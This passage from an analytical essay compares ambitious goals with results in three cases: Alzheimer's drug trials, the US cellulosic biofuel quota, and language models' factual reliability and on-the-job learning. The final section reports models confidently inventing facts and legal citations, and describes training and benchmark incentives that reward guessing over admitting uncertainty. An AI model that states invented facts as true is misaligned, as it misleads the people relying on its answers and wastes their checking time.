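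Animal tests are a poor guide to whether an Alzheimer's drug will work in people. Mice do not get the disease naturally, so researchers give them human genes that cause plaques, which reproduces only part of it. Many drugs that target amyloid improved the behaviour of these mice, but Cummings and his colleagues reported in 2014 that no class of them had worked in people.

Human trials are slow, and their results are noisy. Most trials now use a scale called the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and a relative and scores six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 (healthy) and 18. People with early disease typically get about two points worse in 18 months, but some decline much faster than others. If these changes have a standard deviation of σ points and a drug reduces the average decline by Δ points, a trial needs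 roughly

*n* = 21 × (σ / Δ)²

people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect. Lecanemab's effect was 0.45 points, and its trial results imply that σ is about 2.2, so *n* comes to about 500.

Phase 2 trials, which are meant to show whether a large trial is worthwhile, are much smaller. *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline* (Cummings, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that phase 2 trials of antibodies and similar drugs had an average of 220 participants. With 110 people in each group, a trial would miss a drug as effective as lecanemab about two times in three. Phase 3 trials of such drugs take about six and a half years, including more than three years to recruit patients. A company that waited for each result before planning the next trial could run only three in twenty years, whereas a driverless car company can change its software and test it again within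 days.

Treatment also starts late. In people with rare mutations that make Alzheimer's almost certain, amyloid starts to rise about 19 years before symptoms are expected, according to the Alzheimer's Association. By the time of diagnosis, many nerve cells have died, and no drug can restore them.

### The dispute over amyloid

In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that a build-up of amyloid starts Alzheimer's disease and leads to tau tangles, cell death and dementia. Most attempts to slow the disease have relied on this amyloid hypothesis.

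The best evidence that amyloid causes Alzheimer's is genetic. Mutations in three genes involved in making amyloid cause the disease, often in middle age, and a rare mutation found in Iceland that reduces amyloid production protects against it. This would be hard to explain if amyloid were only a by-product of the disease. Supporters of this view can also explain many of the failed trials. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (Bernath, Brosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that early antibodies such as solanezumab mainly attached to single amyloid molecules and did not reduce plaques. Lecanemab and donanemab do remove plaques, and they slow decline.

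Critics reply that inherited cases make up less than 5 percent of Alzheimer's cases, and that the rest may start differently. Guth cites a 2013 study in which a third of people without dementia had as much amyloid and tau as diagnosed patients. Symptoms also match the amount of tau in the brain more closely than the amount of amyloid. Several drugs have removed amyloid without helping patients. Gantenerumab clears plaques but failed in two large trials. Sabirnetug lowered amyloid but missed its cognitive target in phase 2, so its developer stopped work on it (Walters, *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial*, October 2026).

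Both sets of facts would make sense if amyloid starts the disease but matters much less once symptoms appear. Researchers are testing this by giving antibodies to people who have plaques but no symptoms. In one study, a small group of people with inherited Alzheimer's mutations took gantenerumab for an average of eight years and seemed to develop symptoms later than expected, but this part of the study had no placebo group. Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis have blamed earlier failures on late treatment, so a failed prevention trial would be much stronger evidence against it than another failure in people who already have symptoms.

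### Lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab's developers, Eisai and Biogen, randomly assigned 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's and confirmed amyloid to infusions of the drug or a placebo every two weeks. Eli Lilly ran a similar trial of donanemab in 1,736 people, with infusions every four weeks. After 18 months, people on lecanemab had declined 0.45 points, or 27 percent, less than those on placebo. People on donanemab had declined about 0.7 points, or 29 percent, less than those on placebo.

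If decline is steady, patients who take lecanemab for 18 months decline as much as they would have in about 13 months without it (0.73 × 18), so they gain about five months. The gain may keep growing with longer treatment, but the comparison with placebo ended at 18 months.

Many patients would not notice this difference, because they still get worse and cannot know how they would have done without the drug. The smallest change a clinician can record in any one area of the scale is half a point, which is more than lecanemab's average effect. Researchers usually define a noticeable change as one or two points. That may be too strict a test for a drug that slows a gradual disease, though. Guth cites a 2025 analysis which found that even a drug that completely stopped mild Alzheimer's dementia from progressing would not meet the published threshold. Five more months of managing one's own money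 could matter a great deal to a family, even if nobody could tell that the drug was responsible.

Both drugs can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (April 2026) reviewed 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It found swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on anti-amyloid antibodies and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. Most cases cause no symptoms, but a few patients have had seizures or died, so doctors must monitor everyone with repeated brain scans. Cochrane found no overall increase in deaths.

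Cochrane called the antibodies' effect on cognition "trivial". Many Alzheimer's researchers objected, because 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that their makers had withdrawn, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. Their objection is a good one if the question is whether any of the antibodies work, since averaging a useful drug with several useless ones hides its effect. But even when lecanemab and donanemab are assessed separately, their effects are only 0.45 to 0.7 points.

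### One hypothesis and weak measures of success

Guth classified 497 phase 2 and phase 3 trials from 2010 to 2026 and found that 153 targeted amyloid and only 23 targeted tau. Often, several companies pursued almost the same idea. For example, five drugs blocked BACE, an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, and all five had failed by the end of 2019 (Sabbagh, 2020, *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline 2020*).

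Five attempts at the same idea are worth much less than five different ones. Suppose each drug has a 20 percent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

But if all five depend on the same hypothesis, so that either all work or all fail, the chance stays at 20 percent. A forecaster who counts projects or dollars would miss this difference.

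A large market can encourage this kind of duplication, because even a small share would repay a company that copies its rivals' approach. Guth also blames institutions. Amyloid researchers sat on the panels that awarded grants, regulators had accepted plaque removal as a sign of benefit, and executives could continue a doomed project and blame biology when it failed. Dennis Selkoe, a leading supporter of the amyloid hypothesis, replies that researchers chose amyloid because the evidence for it was strong.

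Some of Guth's evidence is weak. He argues that 10 of the 12 largest trials stopped because the drug did not work, but he chose those 12 from trials that had ended early, which left out the successful trials of lecanemab and donanemab that were large enough to qualify. He also shows that other theories had been published before each trial began, but that is true of most research and does not make those theories more promising.

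The pressure to find a drug also led companies and regulators to accept weak evidence. Small trials can rarely detect that a drug slows decline, so many companies relied on changes in a biomarker, a biological measurement such as the amount of amyloid in the brain, to justify large trials. In *The need for thorough phase II studies in medicines development*, Gray, Fleet and Winblad (2015) consider this an important reason why so many phase 3 trials failed.

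In March 2019 Biogen stopped its two large trials of aducanumab because an early analysis predicted failure, but seven months later it announced that fuller data from one of them were positive. Patient groups campaigned for approval, and in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug because it removed plaques, although the agency's scientific advisers had almost unanimously recommended rejecting it. Medicare then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and few patients ever took it. Demand had helped bring aducanumab to market without clear evidence that it benefited patients.

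### Would other approaches have done better?

The largest recent test of a different approach used semaglutide, which doctors already prescribed for diabetes and obesity. People with diabetes who took drugs of this type had developed dementia less often, and researchers hoped that semaglutide would reduce inflammation and help the brain use energy. Its maker, Novo Nordisk, called the project a lottery ticket but still ran two phase 3 trials with 3,808 people in total. Both missed their main target (Patient Care Online, 2025). Semaglutide improved some biomarkers of Alzheimer's but did not help cognition, so biomarkers can also mislead researchers about drugs that do not target amyloid.

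Drugs aimed at tau, the immune system and other targets have also failed since 2022. These failures weaken the argument that the amyloid hypothesis held back an obvious cure. But few of the alternatives had as many attempts as amyloid, so the concentration on amyloid may still have done harm. Companies now test a wider range of targets. Over ten years, amyloid's share of the drugs in trials fell from 33 percent to about 20 percent, and tau's rose from 6 percent to about 20 percent, according to the Alzheimer’s Association's *Alzheimer’s Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026).

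### What persistence achieved

Bernath and her colleagues argue that persistence succeeded, since antibodies against amyloid are the only drugs that have slowed decline in large trials. Lecanemab supports their case well. In 2017 it missed the main target of its phase 2 trial, and a company with a strict rule about such failures would have dropped it. Eisai and Biogen continued because results at 18 months looked better than those at 12. But companies were just as persistent with BACE inhibitors, which failed. Nobody could have known in advance which of the two approaches would work.

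Persistent research also produced results slowly. The first drug to clearly slow the disease won full approval 31 years after Hardy and Higgins published their hypothesis. When the US government's 2025 deadline passed, two drugs could slow early Alzheimer's by a little over a quarter, but none could stop or prevent it.

Work on tau may now be producing an effective drug too. Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that diranersen, which reduces the production of tau, slowed decline by 38 percent over 96 weeks in a phase 2 trial, a difference of 1.09 points. This is larger than the effect of either approved antibody. But the result comes from the dose with the most convincing results, and picking the best of several doses tends to exaggerate a drug's effect, so a larger trial may well find a smaller effect.

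## Fuel from wood and straw

Companies that tried to make fuel from wood and straw had much less reason to worry about buyers than makers of Alzheimer's drugs, who cannot be sure that insurers will pay, as Biogen found with aducanumab. In 2007 the US Congress expanded the Renewable Fuel Standard, a law that makes oil refiners and importers use renewable fuel, and added a separate quota for cellulosic biofuel, which comes from the woody, inedible parts of plants. No company was producing it commercially at the time. Of the seven cases, this is the nearest to an experiment in which the government guarantees demand and waits for the technology.

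Congress wanted to replace imported oil without turning ever more corn into fuel. In 2006 President George W. Bush set a goal of making ethanol from wood and straw "practical and competitive within six years". The original 2005 law required 250 million gallons in 2013. The 2007 version raised the 2013 requirement to 1 billion gallons and required 16 billion in 2022, more than a tenth of the volume of gasoline Americans use in a year.

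### How the quota worked

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme through tradable credits. Each gallon of ethanol earns one credit, and other renewable fuels earn credits according to their energy content. Refiners and importers must hand in credits in proportion to the gasoline and diesel they sell, and can buy credits if they run short, so renewable fuel producers earn money from both the fuel and its credits. The Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026) explains that a gallon of cellulosic fuel counts towards three of the law's quotas at once, so its credit can be worth more than one for corn ethanol.

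Congress also planned for failure. When EPA expects production to fall short of the target, the law directs it to lower the requirement, as EPA (2024) noted in a decision on refiners' obligations. It must then sell waiver credits, which refiners can use in place of cellulosic fuel. Before an adjustment for inflation, the price of a waiver credit in dollars per gallon is

max(0.25, 3.00 − *g*)

where *g* is the recent average wholesale price of gasoline. The guarantee was therefore weaker than the headline targets suggest. Refiners never had to buy fuel that did not exist, and they could pay a fee instead of buying fuel that did. But a producer who could make the fuel for less than the price of gasoline plus the credit could expect to sell all of it.

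### Targets and output

EPA cut the first target, for 2010, from 100 million gallons to 6.5 million, and companies produced no qualifying fuel that year or the next. EPA required about 10.5 million gallons for 2012, but producers earned credits for about 20,000 gallons. A federal court threw out the 2012 requirement because EPA had deliberately been optimistic in setting it, to encourage the industry.

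The table gives volumes in millions of gallons, adjusted to the energy content of ethanol. The output figures for 2013 come from the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*, and the later ones from EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2025), a draft analysis of the programme.

| Year | Target in the 2007 law | Final requirement | Liquid fuel produced | Biogas counted |
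|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 | None |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 4 | 186 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 11 | 403 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 1 | 662 |
| 2024 | No target | 1,010 | 43 | 971 |

Biogas is mostly methane, which bacteria give off as they digest waste in landfills and sewage works. The EPA began counting it towards the cellulosic quota in 2014. Almost all of the growth in the table comes from that decision, and very little from the liquid fuel that Congress and investors had expected.

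### From straw to ethanol

Making ethanol from corn stalks or straw takes four main steps:

1. Machines shred the bales, remove soil and stones, and feed the material into a reactor.
2. Steam, usually with an acid or ammonia, loosens the lignin that stiffens the plant, so that enzymes can reach the cellulose. Engineers call this pretreatment.
3. Over several days, enzymes cut the cellulose and a related material, hemicellulose, into simple sugars.
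4. Yeast or bacteria ferment the sugars into ethanol, which the plant then distils.

Corn starch, like cellulose, is a chain of sugar molecules, but it is much easier to break down because plants store it as food, whereas they use cellulose for support. Much of the sugar in hemicellulose is xylose, which ordinary brewing yeast cannot ferment, so companies also had to engineer microbes that could.

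All of these steps worked in laboratories before 2007. Unlike fusion power, ethanol from wood had already been produced commercially. A plant in South Carolina began making it from sawmill waste in 1910, using acid instead of enzymes. The technical challenge was making the fuel continuously, on a large scale and at a price drivers would pay.

The worst problems often occurred at the start of the process. Laboratories had mostly used small, clean, evenly ground samples, but bales from a field contain grit that wears out machinery, and wet bales behave differently from dry ones. If the material jams before reaching the hot, pressurised reactor, every later step stops too. This was foreseeable, because Edward Merrow, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had found in the 1980s that new plants processing raw solids usually ran far below their intended capacity, while plants handling liquids and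 gases came much closer to theirs.

Enzymes also cost more than promoters had hoped. Making a gallon of ethanol from starch takes only a few cents' worth of enzymes. Daniel Klein-Marcuschamer and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the enzymes for a gallon of cellulosic ethanol would cost between $0.68 and $1.47, depending on how much of the sugar became fuel.

Downtime raised the cost of each gallon by spreading a plant's fixed costs over fewer gallons. POET-DSM, a joint venture between an American ethanol company and a Dutch chemicals company, spent $275 million on a plant in Emmetsburg, Iowa, that was supposed to make 20 million gallons a year. If its owners needed to recover 10 percent of the building cost each year, or $27.5 million, that would add $1.38 to the cost of a gallon at full output and $5.50 at a quarter of full output, before the cost of straw, enzymes or staff. A plant that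 keeps stopping also earns little from a credit paid on each gallon sold.

### What happened to the plants

The Emmetsburg plant, which made ethanol from corn cobs, leaves and stalks, opened in September 2014 with about $120 million of federal and state support. Three years later POET-DSM announced that it had solved its pretreatment problems and was getting 70 gallons from a ton of material, about two thirds of the theoretical maximum. It also planned to make its own enzymes on site to save money. The company stopped commercial production in November 2019 and blamed EPA's management of the fuel programme.

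DuPont opened a larger plant in Nevada, Iowa, in October 2015. It cost about $225 million and was designed to make 30 million gallons a year from corn stalks supplied by some 500 farms. DuPont put it up for sale two years later, after merging with Dow. The German company Verbio bought it and converted it to make biogas from corn stalks.

KiOR used heat and a catalyst instead of enzymes. Its plant in Columbus, Mississippi, which cost more than $200 million, turned pine chips into an oil that the company could refine into gasoline and diesel. The plant made less than a million gallons in 2013, against a planned capacity of about 13 million, and KiOR went bankrupt the next year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later accused the company of misleading investors about how much fuel it could get from a ton of wood.

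The two Iowa plants should have been able to make 50 million gallons a year. From 2016 to 2020, the country's annual supply of liquid cellulosic fuel never exceeded 12 million gallons, and some of that came from corn kernels.

### Oil prices, policy and time

The waiver credit partly protected cellulosic fuel producers from cheap oil, which the fuel's supporters often blame. Crude fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, just as the Iowa plants were starting up. That would have ruined a producer who relied only on gasoline prices, but the credit's price rises as gasoline gets cheaper. The formula sets the credit at $0.25 when gasoline is $2.80 a gallon and at $1.50 when gasoline is $1.50, for totals of $3.05 and $3.00. The actual credit price rose from $0.64 in 2015 to $2.00 in 2017. However, the formula used past gasoline prices, and investors had to trust that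 the programme would last.

More recent prices also count against this explanation. Cellulosic credits averaged $2.34 a gallon in 2025, according to farmdoc daily (2026), a University of Illinois publication, and producers could sell the ethanol as well, but this did not bring back ethanol from straw. The Swiss company Clariant began making ethanol from wheat straw in Romania around the start of 2022, when oil was expensive. At the end of 2023, it announced the plant's closure after failing to get it running as planned.

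Policy uncertainty better explains part of what happened. EPA set the 2014 requirement in November 2015, two years late, according to the Congressional Research Service's dates. Both Iowa plants therefore opened before their owners knew how much cellulosic fuel refiners would have to use that year. A company deciding whether to build could also see that EPA would cut any target the industry missed. These cuts, known as waivers, still cause disputes. In 2025 the biogas industry's trade group objected to EPA cutting the 2024 requirement after the year had ended (RNG Coalition, 2025). S&P Global reported a plausible legal argument that EPA's duty to sell waiver credits applies only when it cuts the volumes for 2010 to 2022.

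Uncertainty can explain why investors did not fund more plants, but it does not explain why the existing ones made so little, since a company that has already built a plant has a strong reason to run it. From 2016 to 2020, EPA based its requirements on an expected 86 million gallons of liquid cellulosic fuel, and producers supplied about 40 million. They fell short in each of the five years, including those before the pandemic, so the reduced quotas did not hold production down.

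Diesel made from vegetable oil and animal fat is a useful comparison, because its producers sold under the same law and faced the same oil prices. They have historically supplied more than their quota, according to EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), the final rule for 2026 and 2027. In 2025, 19 American plants each made an average of 248 million gallons of renewable diesel, the kind that most closely resembles ordinary diesel. The comparison is imperfect because these producers also had generous incentives in California and a tax credit of $1 a gallon, though cellulosic producers had a credit of $1.01. The biggest difference was that engineers already knew how to turn fat into diesel reliably.

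The argument that the industry had too little time holds for the 2022 target. Supplying 16 billion gallons would have taken 533 plants the size of DuPont's and cost about $120 billion. To open them all between the end of 2015 and the end of 2022, companies would have had to finish one roughly every five days. The industry would almost certainly have missed the target even if the first plants had worked perfectly.

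A fairer test is whether a few plants could run well. The case for more time is weaker on this test, but it has some support. POET-DSM reported real improvement after three years, and its owners gave it only two more. In Brazil, the sugar company Raízen started making ethanol from crushed cane in 2014 and added a plant about twice as large in 2023. A sugar mill has already collected, cleaned and crushed the cane, so Raízen avoids much of the difficulty that the Iowa plants had with corn stalks. But American companies have had 19 years since the law passed. According to EPA's 2026 rule, no producer has achieved sustained production in the United States of any cellulosic fuel other than biogas and ethanol from corn kernels.

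### Counting biogas as success

The legal definition of cellulosic biofuel covers any fuel made from cellulose or related plant material that cuts greenhouse gas emissions enough. Landfill biogas qualifies because the paper and wood it comes from contain plenty of cellulose. But landfill operators had collected this gas for decades, and turning it into vehicle fuel mainly requires cleaning and compressing it, so counting it as cellulosic biofuel did not mean that anyone had learned to make ethanol cheaply from straw.

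The result for 2022 depends heavily on the definition of success. The industry supplied 663 million gallons of qualifying fuel, which was 105 percent of the final requirement of 630 million but only 4 percent of the original target of 16 billion. Liquid fuel alone was about 0.006 percent of the original target. Someone who had forecast in 2007 that guaranteed demand would create a large cellulosic fuel industry could cite the 105 percent figure and claim to have been right.

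Demand did have a large effect on biogas. Credits for vehicle fuel made from biogas rose from 140 million in 2015 to 971 million in 2024, and EPA attributes this growth to the credit's value. The money led companies to expand a technology that already worked, much as air conditioner makers responded to higher energy prices in the 1980s with improvements they already knew how to make.

Even biogas is now running short of customers, because it counts towards the quota only when vehicles use it, and the United States has few trucks and buses that run on natural gas. EPA expects the number of these vehicles to limit how much biogas counts in 2026 and 2027. It also cut the 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion gallons to 1.21 billion, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported, and the biogas industry has challenged the cut in court.

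*Bioethanol moves from promise to practice*, an article in the trade magazine Biofuels International, describes the science of making ethanol from plant waste as proven and commercial operation as harder. The American producers that have managed commercial operation are existing corn ethanol plants. According to farmdoc daily, they add enzymes that convert some of the kernel's fibre in the tanks they already use to ferment the starch. The fibre comes with corn they were already buying.

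This method avoids most of the problems that stopped the Iowa plants, but it cannot supply much fuel. EPA assumes that 90 percent of corn ethanol plants will use it and that about 1 percent of their output will count as cellulosic. With total American ethanol production at about 16.5 billion gallons a year, that comes to

16.5 billion × 0.90 × 0.01 ≈ 150 million gallons

or just under 1 percent of the original target for 2022. For 2026 and 2027, EPA projects no cellulosic fuel from any source except biogas and corn kernels.

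## Language models that state facts reliably and learn on the job

Most of the money from the American quota for fuel from straw went to landfill gas, which was easier to supply. Buyers of language models have accepted substitutes too. They want a model to state facts reliably and to get better at a particular job with practice, as a new employee does. Developers have made real progress on facts but less on learning, and they also sell workarounds for both missing capabilities.

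### What invented answers cost

Researchers call it a hallucination when a language model confidently states something plausible but false. The best-documented examples come from courts. By June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. The increase probably reflects wider use of AI and more suspicious judges, since the models were getting more accurate over the same period. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee for an Australian government report after a researcher found invented references in it.

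Because models hallucinate, most customers have to spend time checking their output. Suppose a model takes a minute to draft a legal memo that would take a lawyer three hours, and the memo has 30 citations that each take four minutes to look up. Checking them takes two hours, so the lawyer saves only one. If the model never invented citations, the lawyer would save those two hours as well, worth $600 at $300 an hour. In the 1960s, the time editors spent correcting machine translations used up most of the savings in the same way.

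### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucination to both main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. This works well for spelling, but not for facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. The researchers asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

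Their proof turns the model into a true-or-false test. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen falsehoods, and count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that does badly on this test must also produce falsehoods when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible false ones. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is small if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they usually are after pretraining. So a model that misjudges a tenth of the statements will produce falsehoods about a fifth of the time or more.

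For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

A model could still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and his colleagues think models seldom do this because of the second stage, post-training, in which developers tune them to do well on tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and his colleagues want test designers to state a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, so that a guess raises the expected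 score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. The penalty is one point when *t* is 50 percent and nine points when it is 90 percent.

Test scores are probably not the only cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points to the people who rate answers during training, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof still allows a very low error rate on the questions people actually ask. The same review cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers are right. If they can, developers should be able to cut hallucinations a lot by rewarding models for declining to answer when they are unsure, without first teaching them more facts.

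### Error rates from late 2025 to late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis has tracked this for a year with a benchmark of 6,000 hard questions on law, health, software and other subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that models answer without web search, after an instruction that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right:

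hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero.

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, along with its hallucination rate, its net score or both. The remaining figures in the table can be calculated from those.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
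|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 15% |
| October 2026 (new questions) | Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| October 2026 (new questions) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% |
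| Late 2026 (new questions) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The last three rows are not strictly comparable with the rest because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October. It removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15 percent on the old version to 4 percent on the new one while its accuracy hardly changed, so at least some of its earlier "hallucinations" may have been faults in the questions.

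Models answer more factual questions correctly than they did. On the old questions alone, the best accuracy rose from 39 percent to 67 percent in under a year, according to Artificial Analysis, with Claude Fable 5.1 achieving the higher score. Their tendency to decline rather than answer wrongly has improved much less evenly, and depends more on the developer than on the date. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had a hallucination rate of 88 percent, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. Google had reduced that to 15 percent with Argon by September 2026, although Argon was also five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On the new set, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still gave wrong answers, rather than declining, to half of the questions they did not get right.

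This pattern fits Kalai's explanation. Google could hardly have cut wrong answers so far while losing so few right ones if models had no signal of when they were likely to be wrong. The rate also varies with a single model's settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon a rate of 11 percent when it reasons at length, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4 percent at a medium setting.

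Which model is the most reliable then depends on what a mistake costs. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 is well ahead, with a net score of 67 against 54 for Carbon and 46 for Argon. With Kalai's nine-point penalty for work that needs 90 percent confidence, the order reverses:

- Fable 5.2: 79 − 9 × 12 = −29
- Carbon: 58 − 9 × 4.6 ≈ 17
- Argon: 48 − 9 × 2.1 ≈ 29

Someone brainstorming would do best with Fable. A lawyer with no time to check citations might prefer Argon, even though it would leave half the questions without a full answer. Customers dislike wrong answers but also dislike a model that keeps declining to answer, so demand pulls developers in both directions. Test designers have started to change the incentive. Artificial Analysis now bases 5 percent of its main index on avoiding hallucinations, though it gives accuracy on the same questions 10 percent. Its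 legal benchmark, developed with the legal AI company Harvey, gives no credit to work with a material hallucination.

Models still make mistakes on easy questions too. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent. The standard is demanding because a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time has only about a 90 percent chance of making no errors in a hundred attempts.

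In ordinary use, many chatbots can search the web and link to their sources, so they should make errors less often than the table shows on facts that are easy to look up. But they still need some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", a way of connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know what the letters stand for may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" and find nothing useful. Demand has helped to reduce hallucinations a great deal, and search has let customers work around many that remain, but nobody has solved the problem for work where one invented fact can be expensive.

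### What a model keeps between tasks

Learning on the job is further from a solution. A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally stop changing the weights before release, and all customers use the same copy. During a session, the model can also use its context window, the text it can take into account at once, including documents and the user's corrections. The weights remain unchanged when the session ends.

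When Patel (2025) wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and told the model what was wrong with its version, its next suggestions were good, but it retained none of what it had learned in the next session.

Updating the weights after every session is the obvious remedy, but new training can erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to other numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

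A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, can show how learning a new answer can spoil an old one. Suppose the model's output is *ax* + *by*, and it has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1) by setting both weights to 1. It is then trained to give 3 for the input (1, 0). Only *a* affects that output, so training raises *a* to 3 and doesn't change *b*. The model now gets the new answer right, but gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1). Setting *a* to 3 and *b* to −1 would get both right, but the new example contains no information about *b*.

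Training on old and new examples together prevents much of this forgetting, but it is slow and expensive for a model that learned from trillions of words. Another method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with LoRA forgot less than models retrained in the ordinary way, but usually learned less.

Customers mostly rely on substitutes that don't change the model's weights. Gemini 4 Carbon can take in a million tokens at once, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Processing that much text costs $4 the first time and $0.20 each time the model reuses it, so a firm can cheaply show the model a week's worth of reading before every task. For anything longer, the model or its user has to write notes, which lose detail. Patel found that the coding tool Claude Code would often undo an improvement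 they had worked out together because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it.

Developers can also retrain a model regularly on what users do. In 2025 the software company Cursor was updating its code-completion model several times a day, based on whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions. This is learning from use, but it depends on a clear and immediate signal of success, and it produces one model for everybody instead of one adapted to a particular firm.

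### Patel's forecast and Mowshowitz's reply

Patel thinks the substitutes miss what makes employees valuable. In his June 2025 essay, he imagines a saxophone teacher who gives a student one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. Nobody will learn like this, however good the instructions become, and he thinks this is the only way users can teach models. He still paid human editors because they picked up many small things about his taste and audience that he had never written down.

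He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models. He argued that even simple ideas take time, since OpenAI needed about two years after GPT-4 to release o1, a model that learned to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

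In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that a job contains hundreds of such tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that an employer can't build a training programme for each. He also pointed out that AI companies were paying heavily to train models on particular tools such as Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn those tools by themselves. He expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

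Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, replied to the June essay that Patel had hardly tried the substitutes. Patel had put perhaps a hundred hours into his tools, while employers and schools invest years in a person. If a few corrected paragraphs were enough to teach a model his style, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. A programmer could write the reason for an optimisation in the code, where the model would read it. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough attempts he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He thought the eventual solution would not look much like human learning, and was inclined to bet that both of the capabilities Patel discussed would arrive before their dates.

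Other critics questioned whether the gap was fundamental. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as a model does in reinforcement learning. Models need more examples and are worse at judging their own work, but he saw these as differences of degree and thought some simple retraining would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, gave even odds that the capability would arrive by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

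Mowshowitz's suggestions work best when somebody can write down the relevant knowledge or collect good examples of it. For example, a set of edited paragraphs can convey a taste that the editor couldn't describe. His suggestions work less well when the useful lessons are scattered over months and nobody knows in advance which will matter. Mowshowitz did least to answer this part of Patel's case.

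### The evidence from 2026

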